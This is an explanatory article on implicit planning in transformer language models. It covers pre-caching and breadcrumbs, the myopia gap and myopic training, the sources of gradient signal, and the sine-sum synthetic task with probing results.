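# Implicit planning in transformer language models: evidence from synthetic tasks and from natural language

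## How a transformer can prepare for tokens it has not yet written

Implicit planning is a language model's internal preparation for a later word, without a written plan. A language model is a program that continues text by computing, from the words so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer writes one token at a time, and its basic training adjusts it to predict one token at a time. Yet researchers have found that the internal state of these models contains information about words that come many tokens later. They disagree about why the information is there and when it counts as planning.

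### Positions, layers and hidden states

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in its input. Each hidden state initially encodes the token and its position. The model then updates every hidden state in a fixed series of steps called layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

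A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions: it computes how relevant each of them is to the present one and adds a weighted mixture of what they hold. The second part, a feedforward network, works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the hidden state that is already there, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

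h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feedforward network. Since the layers add, a quantity that enters the hidden state at layer 3 can still be there at layer 20. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens the hidden state at a position, followed up through the layers, to an addressable memory that attention can read from and write to.

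A mask hides later positions from attention, so position 5 can draw on positions 1 to 5 but not on position 6. Position 6 can draw on the hidden state that the layers below have computed at position 5, which may contain much more than the token's identity. This makes preparation possible. If layer 4 computes a quantity at position 5, every later position can read it from layer 5 onwards instead of computing it again. However, attention in layer 10 reads the output of layer 9, so information always moves up as it moves forward. A result that first appears in the last layer at position 5 can therefore reach later positions only through the token that the model writes there.

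After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, it uses the final position, the only one with access to everything written so far. It picks a token, appends it and runs the layers for the new position, leaving the older hidden states unchanged. Every new position gets the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a sum. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts this fixed amount of processing per token with human speakers, who think ahead while they talk. Because the amount is fixed, a hard token might benefit from work the model did at an earlier position, where the next token was easy.

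An earlier position can thus affect a later one through both the text and the hidden states. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit from implicit planning in the same way. Planning is explicit when the plan is part of the model's output, such as reasoning written out before an answer, and implicit when the plan exists only in the hidden states.

### What training scores

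In next-token prediction, the standard training objective, the model runs over existing text and computes probabilities for the next token at every position. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to reduce the sum of these losses. The preceding tokens always come from the real text, even where the model would have written something else, a practice called teacher forcing.

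In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", the loss at "Texas" depends only on the probability of "is". Still, Wu and colleagues start from evidence that simple readouts from a single hidden state can predict tokens beyond the next one to some extent. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues report that the hidden states over a prompt contain information about the whole response that follows, such as its length, the characters in a story or the multiple-choice answer at the end.

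Attention partly explains how a model trained to predict the next token can prepare for later ones. The loss at "Texas" does not depend on "Austin", but the loss at the next position, "is", does, and the prediction there can use the hidden state at "Texas" through attention. If a computation at "Texas" improves that prediction, training can strengthen it, so later tokens can shape earlier computation. This does not show that the information found in hidden states got there this way.

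### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues named two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Both concern features, which are quantities that the hidden state represents, usually as directions in its vector space. Under pre-caching, the model computes a feature for later positions to use, even though it is irrelevant to the current prediction. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that later predictions need too, so later positions reuse them. Wu and colleagues rightly put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they describe pre-caching, because the claim is about what training produces and implies no intention.

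In their example of pre-caching, the model receives a random number at each position and usually has only to return it. When a marker appears in the input, the model must instead multiply each of the ten preceding numbers by ten, take the sines, and return their sum. The sine for the current number is never part of the current answer, but a two-layer model can compute it in the first layer when the number arrives, so that any later position that needs it only has to do the addition. A model that does not prepare in this way has to read ten raw numbers and turn them into ten sines within a single layer, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

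Breadcrumbs are common in ordinary prose. A model halfway through a French sentence needs to represent that the language is French to predict the next word well. The word twenty places on will also be French, so a readout from the current hidden state can predict something about that later word, even though the model computed nothing specifically to help predict it.

In both examples, later positions read earlier states and benefit from them. The examples differ in whether the feature also helps the current prediction. To test for this difference, one could train a model so that the loss at one position cannot change what earlier positions compute, then measure how much higher the loss of the best such model is than that of the best ordinary one. Wu and colleagues call this extra loss the myopia gap. It depends on both the architecture and the data, so the gap for sines may differ from the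 gap for English.

A feature can arise by a third route, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it helps at position 50 will tend to appear at position 5 as well, even if it is useless there. A feature with no use at its current position is therefore not proof of pre-caching.

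### Probes, patching and steering

Three tools supply most of the evidence about trained models. A probe is a small model, often a single linear map, that researchers train to read some quantity from hidden states, such as the word that will end a line of verse. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, or at least that the probe can work it out from them, but not that the language model uses it. Sion (2026) argues in *Before the Choice* that a failed probe is evidence only about that probe and the cases tested. A probe is relevant to the first of three claims that Sion distinguishes: that a hidden state has content about the future, that the model carried out a computation to build that content, and that the content guides the output.

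Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give an example of a hidden state that contains information about a later word but has little effect on which word the model writes. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt could predict which of four common animals would appear, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3 8B at nearly every layer. They then replaced that hidden state, at all layers, with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal did not change.

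That second step is activation patching, which involves running the model on two inputs, inserting a hidden state from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. If it changes in the expected way, the inserted state has a causal effect on the output. Patching does not show which part of the state was responsible, since a hidden state carries many kinds of information, or where the model first computed it. A null result applies only to the patched position, because the model may be getting the same information from somewhere else.

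Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state to push the output in some direction. Maar and colleagues take the mean hidden state over many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the mean over lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token. If the next line then ends in the new rhyme, a change at that token can evidently control a word several tokens later. It is less certain that the model stores similar information there without steering. The position where steering has the greatest effect also need not be where the model settled on the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, swapped the chosen rhyme features for random ones in three small open models and found that these, too, mostly had their greatest effect at the last position before the output, though the effect was far weaker. Steering that is too strong breaks the text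 altogether, and the loss of a rhyme word is then no evidence that steering removed a plan for it.

### Competing definitions of planning

Researchers who use these tools mean different things by planning. Wu and colleagues ask whether a feature is present because later positions need it, even though the current prediction does not. Rofin and colleagues make the second condition precise by calling a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal next-token predictor does not use it.

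Hanna and Ameisen start instead from the everyday sense of planning, working out which steps lead to a goal. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to output that token or concept at least two tokens ahead (forward planning), and it must cause the model to produce a context into which the token fits (backward planning). They based this definition on a study of rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic researchers, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

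Maar and colleagues define the same two terms slightly differently. Forward planning is creating the representation, and backward planning is using it to choose the words in between. Planning is successful only if the representation has a causal effect on the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely. To measure the last condition, they remove the first line of a couplet and the final word of the second line, let the model fill in the missing word, and count how often it produces the intended rhyme even though nothing in the prompt calls for one.

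Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a similar but more mechanical test. To count as evidence of planning, a feature must promote the later "goal" token when passed directly through the model's output layer. Subtracting the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between that and the goal, and remove the goal from the text. If a feature matters only just before its word appears, they call the process improvisation. If the goal token is already in the prompt, or the subtraction produces nonsense, they label the case "can't say", which seems sensible.

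Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, define two grades of evidence. A hidden state contains a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode a later word from it substantially better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing it during generation with the state from a run with a different target rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. In one of their couplets, the first line ends in "fright" and the second in "night". A probe might decode "night" from the line break between them merely because attention has copied "fright" there, even though no later computation uses it. The line break would then contain a planning-compatible representation without being a causally active planning site. Dong and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any encoding of outputs beyond the next token in hidden states as planning.

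Three small cases, all from Hanna and Ameisen, show how these definitions differ. In the table, we assume that a model represents "Austin" at "Texas", and "accountant" at the "is" before the article.

| Text | Can a probe read the later token? | Pre-caching? | Forward planning? | Backward planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, … | Yes | No | Not needed | No |
| The capital of Texas is Austin | Yes | Yes, if later use is why the feature is there | Yes | No |
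| Someone who handles financial records is an accountant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict 8, 10 and probably 20 from its state at 6. But predicting the next number takes only the current number and the rule of adding two. Both serve the next token, so they are purely breadcrumbs. Under Dong and colleagues' usage, the sequence would still count as planned, which is why Hanna and Ameisen reject decodability as a criterion. Ma and Rui's weaker grade avoids this problem partly because it compares positions, and no position stands out if a later number is about equally readable from all of them.

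The Texas sentence is harder because the two definitions classify it differently. If the model looks up "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", deleting that representation would stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, so forward planning is present. Backward planning would require that "Austin" also caused the word "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely, because anyone can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so they conclude that the model is not planning. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the same lookup is pre-caching, because it does nothing for "is" and is there for the benefit of the next position. If one inserts the hidden state of "Ohio" at "Texas" and the model answers "Columbus", the patch shows that the position affects the answer, but the model may have received only the name of the state and looked up the capital afterwards. To show that "Austin" was already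 there, one has to remove "Austin" and leave "Texas" in place.

The verdicts are reversed for the accountant example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token is "a" or "an", and the choice depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" leads the model to choose "an", it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and "an" in turn makes "accountant" more likely by excluding "bookkeeper". Their experiments found features of this kind. But the representation directly helps predict the very next token, so it is not pre-caching, and training would still favor it even if every later loss were ignored. The example also fails Nainani and colleagues' test, if the test is taken literally, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" for the subtraction to change.

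Pre-caching and backward planning are therefore incompatible when the word that leads up to the planned word is the very next one, but they can coincide over longer stretches. At the line break before "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", a representation of "rabbit" may not help predict "His" but still shape "like a starving" a few tokens later. Such a feature could satisfy every definition above. A low myopia gap would be evidence against such features being common, but not against the accountant example.

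## What the training signal from later tokens does

Pre-caching can arise only if the loss at a later token changes what an earlier position computes. Wu and colleagues isolate this effect by writing the training loss as a sum over positions and supposing that each position has its own copy of the model's weights. They can then see which positions' losses change the computation at a given position.

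### The gradient, term by term

Let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the average losses at positions 1 to n over the training data, and let θ₁ to θₙ be the copies of the weights used at those positions. The total loss is ℓ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ. Since no position can attend to a later one, ℓ₁ depends only on θ₁, ℓ₂ depends on θ₁ and θ₂, and so on.

Training works by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and each training step moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Write g(i, j) for the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the copy at position i. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, describes the idea as changing the weights at position i only and seeing how the loss at position j responds. A real transformer has a single set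 of weights θ, so all the copies are equal, and by the chain rule

dℓ/dθ = the sum of g(i, j) over all pairs with i ≤ j.

If the whole text is the fragment "of Texas is Austin", with one token per word, the model makes three predictions: "Texas" at position 1, "is" at position 2 and "Austin" at position 3. These predictions give six terms.

| Weights used at | Loss on "Texas" | Loss on "is" | Loss on "Austin" |
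|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, "of" | g(1, 1) | g(1, 2) | g(1, 3) |
| Position 2, "Texas" | 0 | g(2, 2) | g(2, 3) |
| Position 3, "is" | 0 | 0 | g(3, 3) |

The three terms on the diagonal improve each position's own prediction. The other three, g(1, 2), g(1, 3) and g(2, 3), change an earlier computation to improve a later prediction, and these are the terms that can produce pre-caching. If a model learns to look up "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", g(2, 3) is the obvious source. The term g(1, 3) combines two routes, because information from position 1 can reach position 3 directly or through position 2.

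For n positions there are n diagonal terms, which concern the next token, and n(n − 1)/2 off-diagonal terms, which concern later tokens. With 64 positions, there are 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Wu and colleagues measured the combined size of each group in the published training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though it has far fewer terms.

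*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) splits the gradient in the same way, into a "prediction" part and a "state" part. Both parts pass through the same hidden state, so training optimizes that state for two different uses.

This signal travels only through hidden states, not through the model's choice of words. Under teacher forcing, position 3 receives the real token "is" whatever the model predicted at position 2, so a prediction cannot lower a later loss. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that training on existing text therefore rewards computing things early, but not choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict. A comment under the post imagines one network that predicts a Fibonacci number and a second that predicts the next one. The first could help the second by encoding the previous Fibonacci number in the decimal digits of its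 answer, but training never favors this because the second network gets the true number as its input. Likewise, a model that has only learned from existing text writes "an" before "accountant" because people do. The post adds that the argument weakens once models train on text that models have written.

### The myopic model and the myopia gap

In a myopic model, the computation at each position minimizes the loss on that position's own prediction, regardless of its effect on later losses. If each position has its own copy of the weights, training first finds the θ₁ that minimizes ℓ₁, then holds θ₁ fixed and finds the θ₂ that minimizes ℓ₂, and so on to the end of the text.

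With a single set of weights, we cannot define myopia by minimizing each ℓᵢ over θ, because changing θ also changes the earlier hidden states that position i reads. Minimizing the loss at "is" would then also improve the computation at "Texas", which the definition is supposed to exclude. Wu and colleagues therefore separate two roles of the weights. Let f(x, y) be the total loss when weights x produce all the earlier hidden states and weights y do the computation at the current position. A set of weights θ̃ is myopic if y = θ̃ minimizes f(θ̃, y). This means that when θ̃ produces the earlier hidden states, no other weights at the current position would predict the next token better on average.

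The myopia gap is the total loss of the best myopic model minus that of the best model without the restriction:

gap = min ℓ(θ̃) over myopic θ̃ − min ℓ(θ) over all θ

It cannot be negative, because every myopic model is also a candidate for the second minimum.

This definition restricts only the losses, so a myopic model can still compute features for later positions. Suppose a model solves the earlier sine task exactly by computing each sine when the number arrives. Its loss is zero at every position, so no other weights could do better at the current position, and the model counts as myopic. The gap is then zero, although the model clearly prepares for later positions. Taken literally, the gap detects only preparation that raises the loss at the current position. The large difference Wu and colleagues found on this task is between two trained networks, one of which had no training signal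 to compute the sines early.

### Bonus and malus

The gap is also a net figure, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary model does worse at one position in order to do better at another. Suppose a text has two positions, and the best myopic model has a loss of 1.0 at the first and 2.0 at the second. If the best ordinary model has losses of 1.4 and 1.5, its total is 2.9 instead of 3.0, and the gap is only 0.1. But its loss is 0.4 higher at the first position and 0.5 lower at the second. The gap would also be 0.1 if the ordinary model had losses of 1.0 and 1.9, with no increase at the first position.

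Wu and colleagues call the two parts the myopia bonus and the myopia malus. The bonus is what a position gains by ignoring the future, and the malus is what later positions lose as a result. In the first case above, the bonus contributes −0.4 to the gap and the malus +0.5. For a longer text, one starts from the best ordinary model, sets the weights at position 1 to their myopic values and re-optimizes the weights at all later positions. The total loss rises or stays the same. The change in loss at position 1 is that position's bonus, and the combined change at all later positions is its malus. One then repeats this for each later position in turn until every position is myopic. The bonuses and maluses add up to the gap.

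The gap can therefore be small even when the model does a lot of pre-caching, if the pre-caching has little net benefit. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts this kind of trade-off, in which a model uses most of its computation on an easy token to prepare for later tokens, even though this makes its predictions slightly worse.

Calculating every bonus would take a separate training run for each position. Wu and colleagues use a cheaper quantity, the local myopia bonus, which applies to one particular trained model with weights θ*. They freeze that model and train a second network that reads the frozen model's hidden states at all earlier positions but does its own work at the current one. The local myopia bonus is the largest possible improvement:

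local bonus at θ* = f(θ*, θ*) − min f(θ*, y) over all y

It is zero or positive because it counts the gain as an improvement. The bonus within the gap counts the gain as a change in loss, and since an improvement lowers the loss, that bonus is zero or negative.

A high local bonus would mean that the trained model could predict the next token much better if it stopped preparing for later ones. A low local bonus means that this preparation barely worsens next-token prediction, but the model may still prepare a great deal. The exact solver of the sine task, for example, has a local bonus of zero, yet its later answers depend entirely on sines it computed earlier. So neither the gap nor the local bonus is enough alone. Together they are more informative, because a small gap means that preparation has little net benefit, and a small local bonus makes it unlikely that a large benefit to later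 tokens is being offset by a large loss on the next one. Wu and colleagues found both to be small in GPT-2, with a gap of 0.12 and a local bonus of 0.02 per token.

### Myopic gradient descent

To train a myopic model, Wu and colleagues keep the diagonal terms of the gradient and delete the rest. With a step size η, each update is

θ ← θ − η [g(1, 1) + g(2, 2) + … + g(n, n)].

In this method, called myopic descent, the model still runs normally, and every position can read all earlier hidden states. Only the gradient calculation changes. It treats those earlier states as constants (a stop-gradient), so no gradient from a later loss flows back through them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments with the same method, in which myopia hurt performance more in larger models, but gives no figures.

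All positions still share the same weights. If g(3, 3) changes them to improve the prediction of "Austin" from the hidden state at "is", the same change alters what the model computes at "Texas". Myopic descent removes only the adjustments that come from a later position reading the earlier state, so the influence through shared weights remains. This influence matters for the account of circuit sharing below.

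Studies also differ in where they cut the training signal. Attention multiplies each hidden state by two weight matrices to get a key, which determines how relevant that position is, and a value, which is the information the later position receives. Wu and colleagues cut before this multiplication, so a later loss can still improve how the model reads earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after the keys and values, which removes that signal too. Their myopic models are therefore more restricted, and the extra losses in the two studies are not directly comparable.

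A similar cut to the training signal can raise the loss considerably in a different kind of model. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that compresses each sentence into a vector and stores it for later sentences to read. Preventing later losses from training the stored vectors raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) from 29.8 to 35.0, an increase of 0.16 in the loss. This result does not carry over directly to a standard transformer, because ordinary attention in this model stays within a sentence and the stored vectors are the only link to earlier text.

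Wu and colleagues prove that myopic descent reaches a myopic model under three conditions on f:

- It is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, like a bowl, and has exactly one minimum.
- It is smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the weights change.
- It is forward-biased, which means roughly that the gradient at the current position depends more on the current weights than on the weights that produced the past. Formally, the matrix of second derivatives in y plus the matrix of mixed second derivatives in x and y must be positive definite when x = y, with a bound on the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue.

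A model with one weight shows why the third condition is necessary. Let f(x, y) = ½(y − kx − 1)², so that the best current weight is kx + 1 if the past weight is x. For k = 0.5, a weight of 2 is myopic, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and descent with small steps reaches it from any starting point. For k = 2, the myopic weight is −1, but descent moves away from it. Starting from 0, the best current weight is 1. Once the weight has risen to 1, the best is 3, then 7, and the weight grows without limit. Forward bias requires k to be less than 1. (Adding a multiple of x² makes the function strongly convex without changing any of these steps, so convexity does not help.)

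The proof compares two runs of myopic descent from different starting weights. Under forward bias, each step of a suitable size shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed proportion, so they converge to the same point. The gradient in y is zero there, which for a strongly convex function means y is at the minimum. If each position had its own weights, forward bias would be unnecessary, because the weights at position 1 would converge first, unaffected by anything later, then those at position 2, and so on.

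These assumptions do not describe real transformers. Swapping two units in a feedforward network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. If the loss had a single minimum, all the units in a layer would therefore have to be identical there, which would make the network useless. The rate at which the gradient changes also has no fixed limit, because layers multiply one another's effects and the rate can grow with the weights. Forward bias is more plausible. Wu and colleagues argue for it because past weights act only through attention, while current weights act through both attention and the feedforward network, but they do not verify it. Their Pythia measurement is consistent with this argument but does not establish it, because it compares gradients and the condition is about second derivatives. They also trained their networks with AdamW,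 which is more elaborate than the plain gradient descent in the theorem.

The theorem shows that deleting the off-diagonal terms is a sensible way to look for a myopic model, but it does not guarantee that training finds the best one, or any. Part of a measured gap may therefore be due to poor training. In a reply that the *Distillation* post quotes, one of the researchers accepts that giving both models the same number of training steps may put the myopic one at a disadvantage, but notes that this would only make the gap look larger. The problem therefore does not undermine the finding of a small gap in GPT-2, but it could exaggerate large gaps found elsewhere.

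### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradient

The myopia gap is one number for a whole model and dataset, so it cannot explain where a particular feature came from. For that, Rofin and colleagues choose a single hidden state, at position i after layer k, and sort the gradient by whether it passes through that state. Let ∇Lⱼ be the gradient of the loss at position j, and ∇Lⱼ(stop) the same gradient when the calculation treats the chosen state as a constant. The difference between them is the part that passes through the state. The three components are

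direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(stop)

pre-cached = the sum of ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ(stop) over all later positions j

shared = the sum of ∇Lⱼ(stop) over all positions.

They add up to the full gradient, since every term with a stop appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. (Losses before position i do not depend on the chosen state, so they contribute only to the shared part.)

For the state at "Texas" after layer 4, the direct component is the training signal from "is" that passes through this state, and the pre-cached component is the signal from "Austin" that passes through it. The shared component is the rest of the signal, including whatever the model learns from using layer 4 at "of" and "is".

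These components do not correspond exactly to the diagonal and off-diagonal terms. A signal from the loss on "is" can pass back through the hidden state at "Texas" to the computation at "of". Wu and colleagues count this as an off-diagonal term because it changes the computation at an earlier position, while Rofin and colleagues count it as direct because it comes from the chosen state's own loss and passes through that state.

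The shared component produces circuit sharing. A model of program code has to track whether a bracket is still open wherever it might need to close one, so the losses at those positions train some layer to compute this feature. The same layer also runs in the middle of a long variable name, where the next token has nothing to do with brackets. The feature appears there too, even if no later position reads it, because training put no pressure on the layer to suppress it.

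Myopic training does not prevent circuit sharing. To prevent it, Rofin and colleagues use m-untied training, in which the model has one set of weights before a chosen position m and another set after it. Later positions can still attend to the keys and values that the first set produces, so gradients from later losses still flow back to the first set through attention, and pre-caching remains possible. If training is both m-untied and myopic, losses after m cannot affect the first set, so features that are useful only after m receive no training signal before m.

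### Attributing a feature to its source

Removing a component shows whether a model can learn a feature without it. Rofin and colleagues also measure how much each component contributed in an ordinary training run. They first train the model and fit a linear probe for the feature, which gives a direction w in the hidden state. The value of the feature is the projection of the hidden state onto w. They then define the feature mismatch between a model during training, θ, and the finished model, θ*, as half the squared difference between their values:

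R = ½ (value in θ − value in θ*)²

The influence of a gradient component is the rate at which R changes as the weights move along that component. By the chain rule, this is the inner product of the component with the gradient of R. Since descent moves the weights against the loss gradient, a component with positive influence brings the feature closer to its final value.

Suppose the value is 0.2 at some point in training and 1.0 in the finished model, so R is 0.32. In the next step, the direct component alone would raise the value by 0.03, the pre-cached component would raise it by 0.05, and the shared component would lower it by 0.01. Multiplying each by the remaining distance of 0.8 gives contributions of 0.024, 0.040 and −0.008, which total 0.056. The value rises to 0.27 and R falls by about 0.054, so the approximation is close for a small step. Summed over all steps, the contributions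 roughly add up to the mismatch at the start of training.

The shared component also includes gradients for layers above the chosen hidden state. Those layers cannot affect the feature, and their gradients contribute nothing to the inner product because R does not depend on those layers.

The simple version of this sum holds for plain gradient descent with small steps. Most researchers train with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each component but use the same step sizes for all three, so that the parts still add up to the real update. They also have to train the model twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data, since they know w and θ* only after the first run. This takes too much compute for a large language model.

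Influence measures how much each of three components of the training signal contributed to a feature, rather than assigning the feature to one of two explanations. All three can contribute to the same feature. But influence does not show what would have happened without a component. If pre-caching supplied most of the signal for a feature, the direct signal might still have produced it more slowly. Influence is also measured along a fixed direction taken from the finished model, so it would miss early progress if the model first represented the same information in a different direction.

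### Circuits that need two attention layers

Deleting the pre-cached signal can prevent a model from learning certain mechanisms. The standard example is the induction head, which predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. At B, a first attention layer copies the identity of the preceding token, A, into the hidden state. When A appears again, a second attention layer finds the position whose state records that A preceded it, and copies B from there. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), both layers are necessary because B and the second A initially have no information in common.

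Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the size only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. They define size as the number of attention heads times the length of the hidden state times the bits of precision.

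The proof uses a problem in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has to find out one of them, but only Alice can send a message. If she does not know which bit he needs, she has to send at least k bits. The proof then constructs a text that alternates Bob's markers with Alice's bits, so that an induction head at the end would output the bit Bob wants. In a single attention layer, each head takes a weighted average over the text, and Alice can summarize her share of that average in a short message. If a small one-layer transformer could do the task, Bob could find his bit from a message of fewer than k bits, which is impossible.

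Myopic training may fail to produce the note "preceded by A", because the note is mainly useful later, when A appears again. If it does not help predict the token after B, or the next token at any other position, neither the direct signal nor circuit sharing can produce it, and the second layer has no note to attend to. Rofin and colleagues conclude that many circuits with more than one attention layer are impossible to learn without pre-caching. On a task they built to require such a circuit, their myopic models reached an accuracy of only 0.76, while ordinary models were almost perfect. Removing circuit sharing does not have this effect, because the later loss can still train the first step through attention.

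That task begins with random tokens, so knowing the preceding token doesn't help predict the next one. It usually does help in English, where the prediction after "York" depends on whether the word before was "New". A myopic language model could therefore learn to copy the preceding token to improve its current prediction, and a second layer could use the copy to build an induction head. How much myopic training worsens predictions on real text depends on how often the first step of a circuit is useless on its own.

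## Purpose-built tasks that require early computation

In ordinary text, it is rarely clear whether an early computation helps the current prediction or only a later one. With artificial data, researchers can choose inputs and answers so that a quantity helps only later predictions. If a trained model still computes that quantity as soon as the input arrives, the loss at later positions is probably the reason. Training without the signal from those losses should then make the model much worse.

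### The sine-sum task

The sine task of Wu and colleagues is the cleanest example. At each of 64 positions, the model receives two numbers. The first, x, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second, z, is a marker that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. All these numbers are independent of one another. The target at position n is

yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ

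The marker determines whether the target is the sum of sines or the current x. The general definition allows any window length a and any multiplier b, but both are 10 in every experiment.

The model is a small version of GPT-2 that outputs a number instead of token probabilities. It has two layers with two attention heads each, hidden states of 128 numbers, and 512 units in each feedforward network. Wu and colleagues compare two algorithms that such a model could use.

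| Step at position n | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Compute sin(10xₙ) and store it | Nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | Read the ten preceding sines | Read the ten preceding raw numbers |
| Layer 2, feedforward | Return the sum of the sines or xₙ, depending on the marker | Compute ten sines, then do the same |

Pre-caching suits a transformer well because a head that gives equal weight to the last ten positions returns the mean of the stored sines, which is the required sum divided by ten. The same head applied to the raw numbers returns their mean, which does not determine the sum of their sines. The brute-force algorithm therefore has to keep ten numbers apart with only two heads, then compute a function of all ten in a single feedforward network. Wu and colleagues stress the second difficulty and cite a bound on the approximation error that worsens exponentially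 with the number of variables. But that bound covers functions in general, and a sum of ten separate sines is a relatively easy case, so the bottleneck in attention may matter more.

For each of four values of p, Wu and colleagues trained one model with ordinary gradient descent and one with myopic descent, which removes the training signal from later losses. Each model trained on 30 million sequences, each used once. The table gives the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. They divided it by p because only about a fraction p of the positions is difficult. The last column gives the chance that none of the ten positions that could use a given sine has a marker.

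| p | Ordinary model | Myopic model | Chance that a sine is never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

When every position has a marker (p = 1), a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic model learned nothing useful in that case. For smaller p, the equivalent baseline outputs x at unmarked positions and zero at marked ones. At p = 0.3, the myopic model's loss is more than 300 times that of the ordinary model.

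More training would probably not have helped the myopic model. In a reply quoted in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’*, one of the researchers recalls that the ordinary model's loss was flat at zero for most of the run, while the myopic model's loss never moved from its starting value. This description fits p = 1 best. At the other three values, the myopic models did 13% to 23% better than the baseline, perhaps because they had found a crude version of the brute-force algorithm.

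The most striking result is for p = 0.01, where a whole sequence contains 0.64 markers on average. Only the next ten positions can use a stored sine, and the probability that none of them has a marker is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The ordinary model still computes the sine of every number, and its loss is less than a tenth of the baseline. It can't compute only the sines it will need, because the markers are independent and nothing at position n indicates whether one is coming. Computing the sine also barely interferes with returning x, which uses very little of the network. Under these conditions, a feature that is used about one time in ten still lowers the loss enough for training to produce it.

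### What each layer holds

The losses alone do not show where the ordinary model computes the sines, so Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on its hidden states over 50,000 sequences. Such a probe can mislead if it can compute the answer from the raw input, but their choice of multiplier, b = 10, rules this out. When x has a standard normal distribution, the covariance of x and sin(bx) is b·exp(−b²/2), and the variance of sin(bx) is close to ½ for large b. With b = 10, the correlation is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear probe on x alone can do no better than predict the average. With b = 1, the correlation would be 0.92, and a probe on x alone would already predict the sine well.

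The argument depends on the probe being linear. The number x determines sin(10x), so a flexible enough probe could compute sin(10x) from x itself, and its success would not show that the model had done so.

Before the first layer, the hidden state at position n correlates only with xₙ. After the first layer, a probe can read sin(10xₙ) from it, but not the sine of any earlier number. The model thus computes each sine at the position where its number appears, as the pre-caching algorithm requires. After the second layer, the hidden state also correlates with the ten earlier sines, and the same neurons correlate with all ten in the same pattern. This is expected if the hidden state stores their sum, because a sum of ten independent terms with equal variance has a correlation of about 0.32 with each term. The current sine and many of the raw numbers remain in the hidden state along other directions,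 which the output step does not use.

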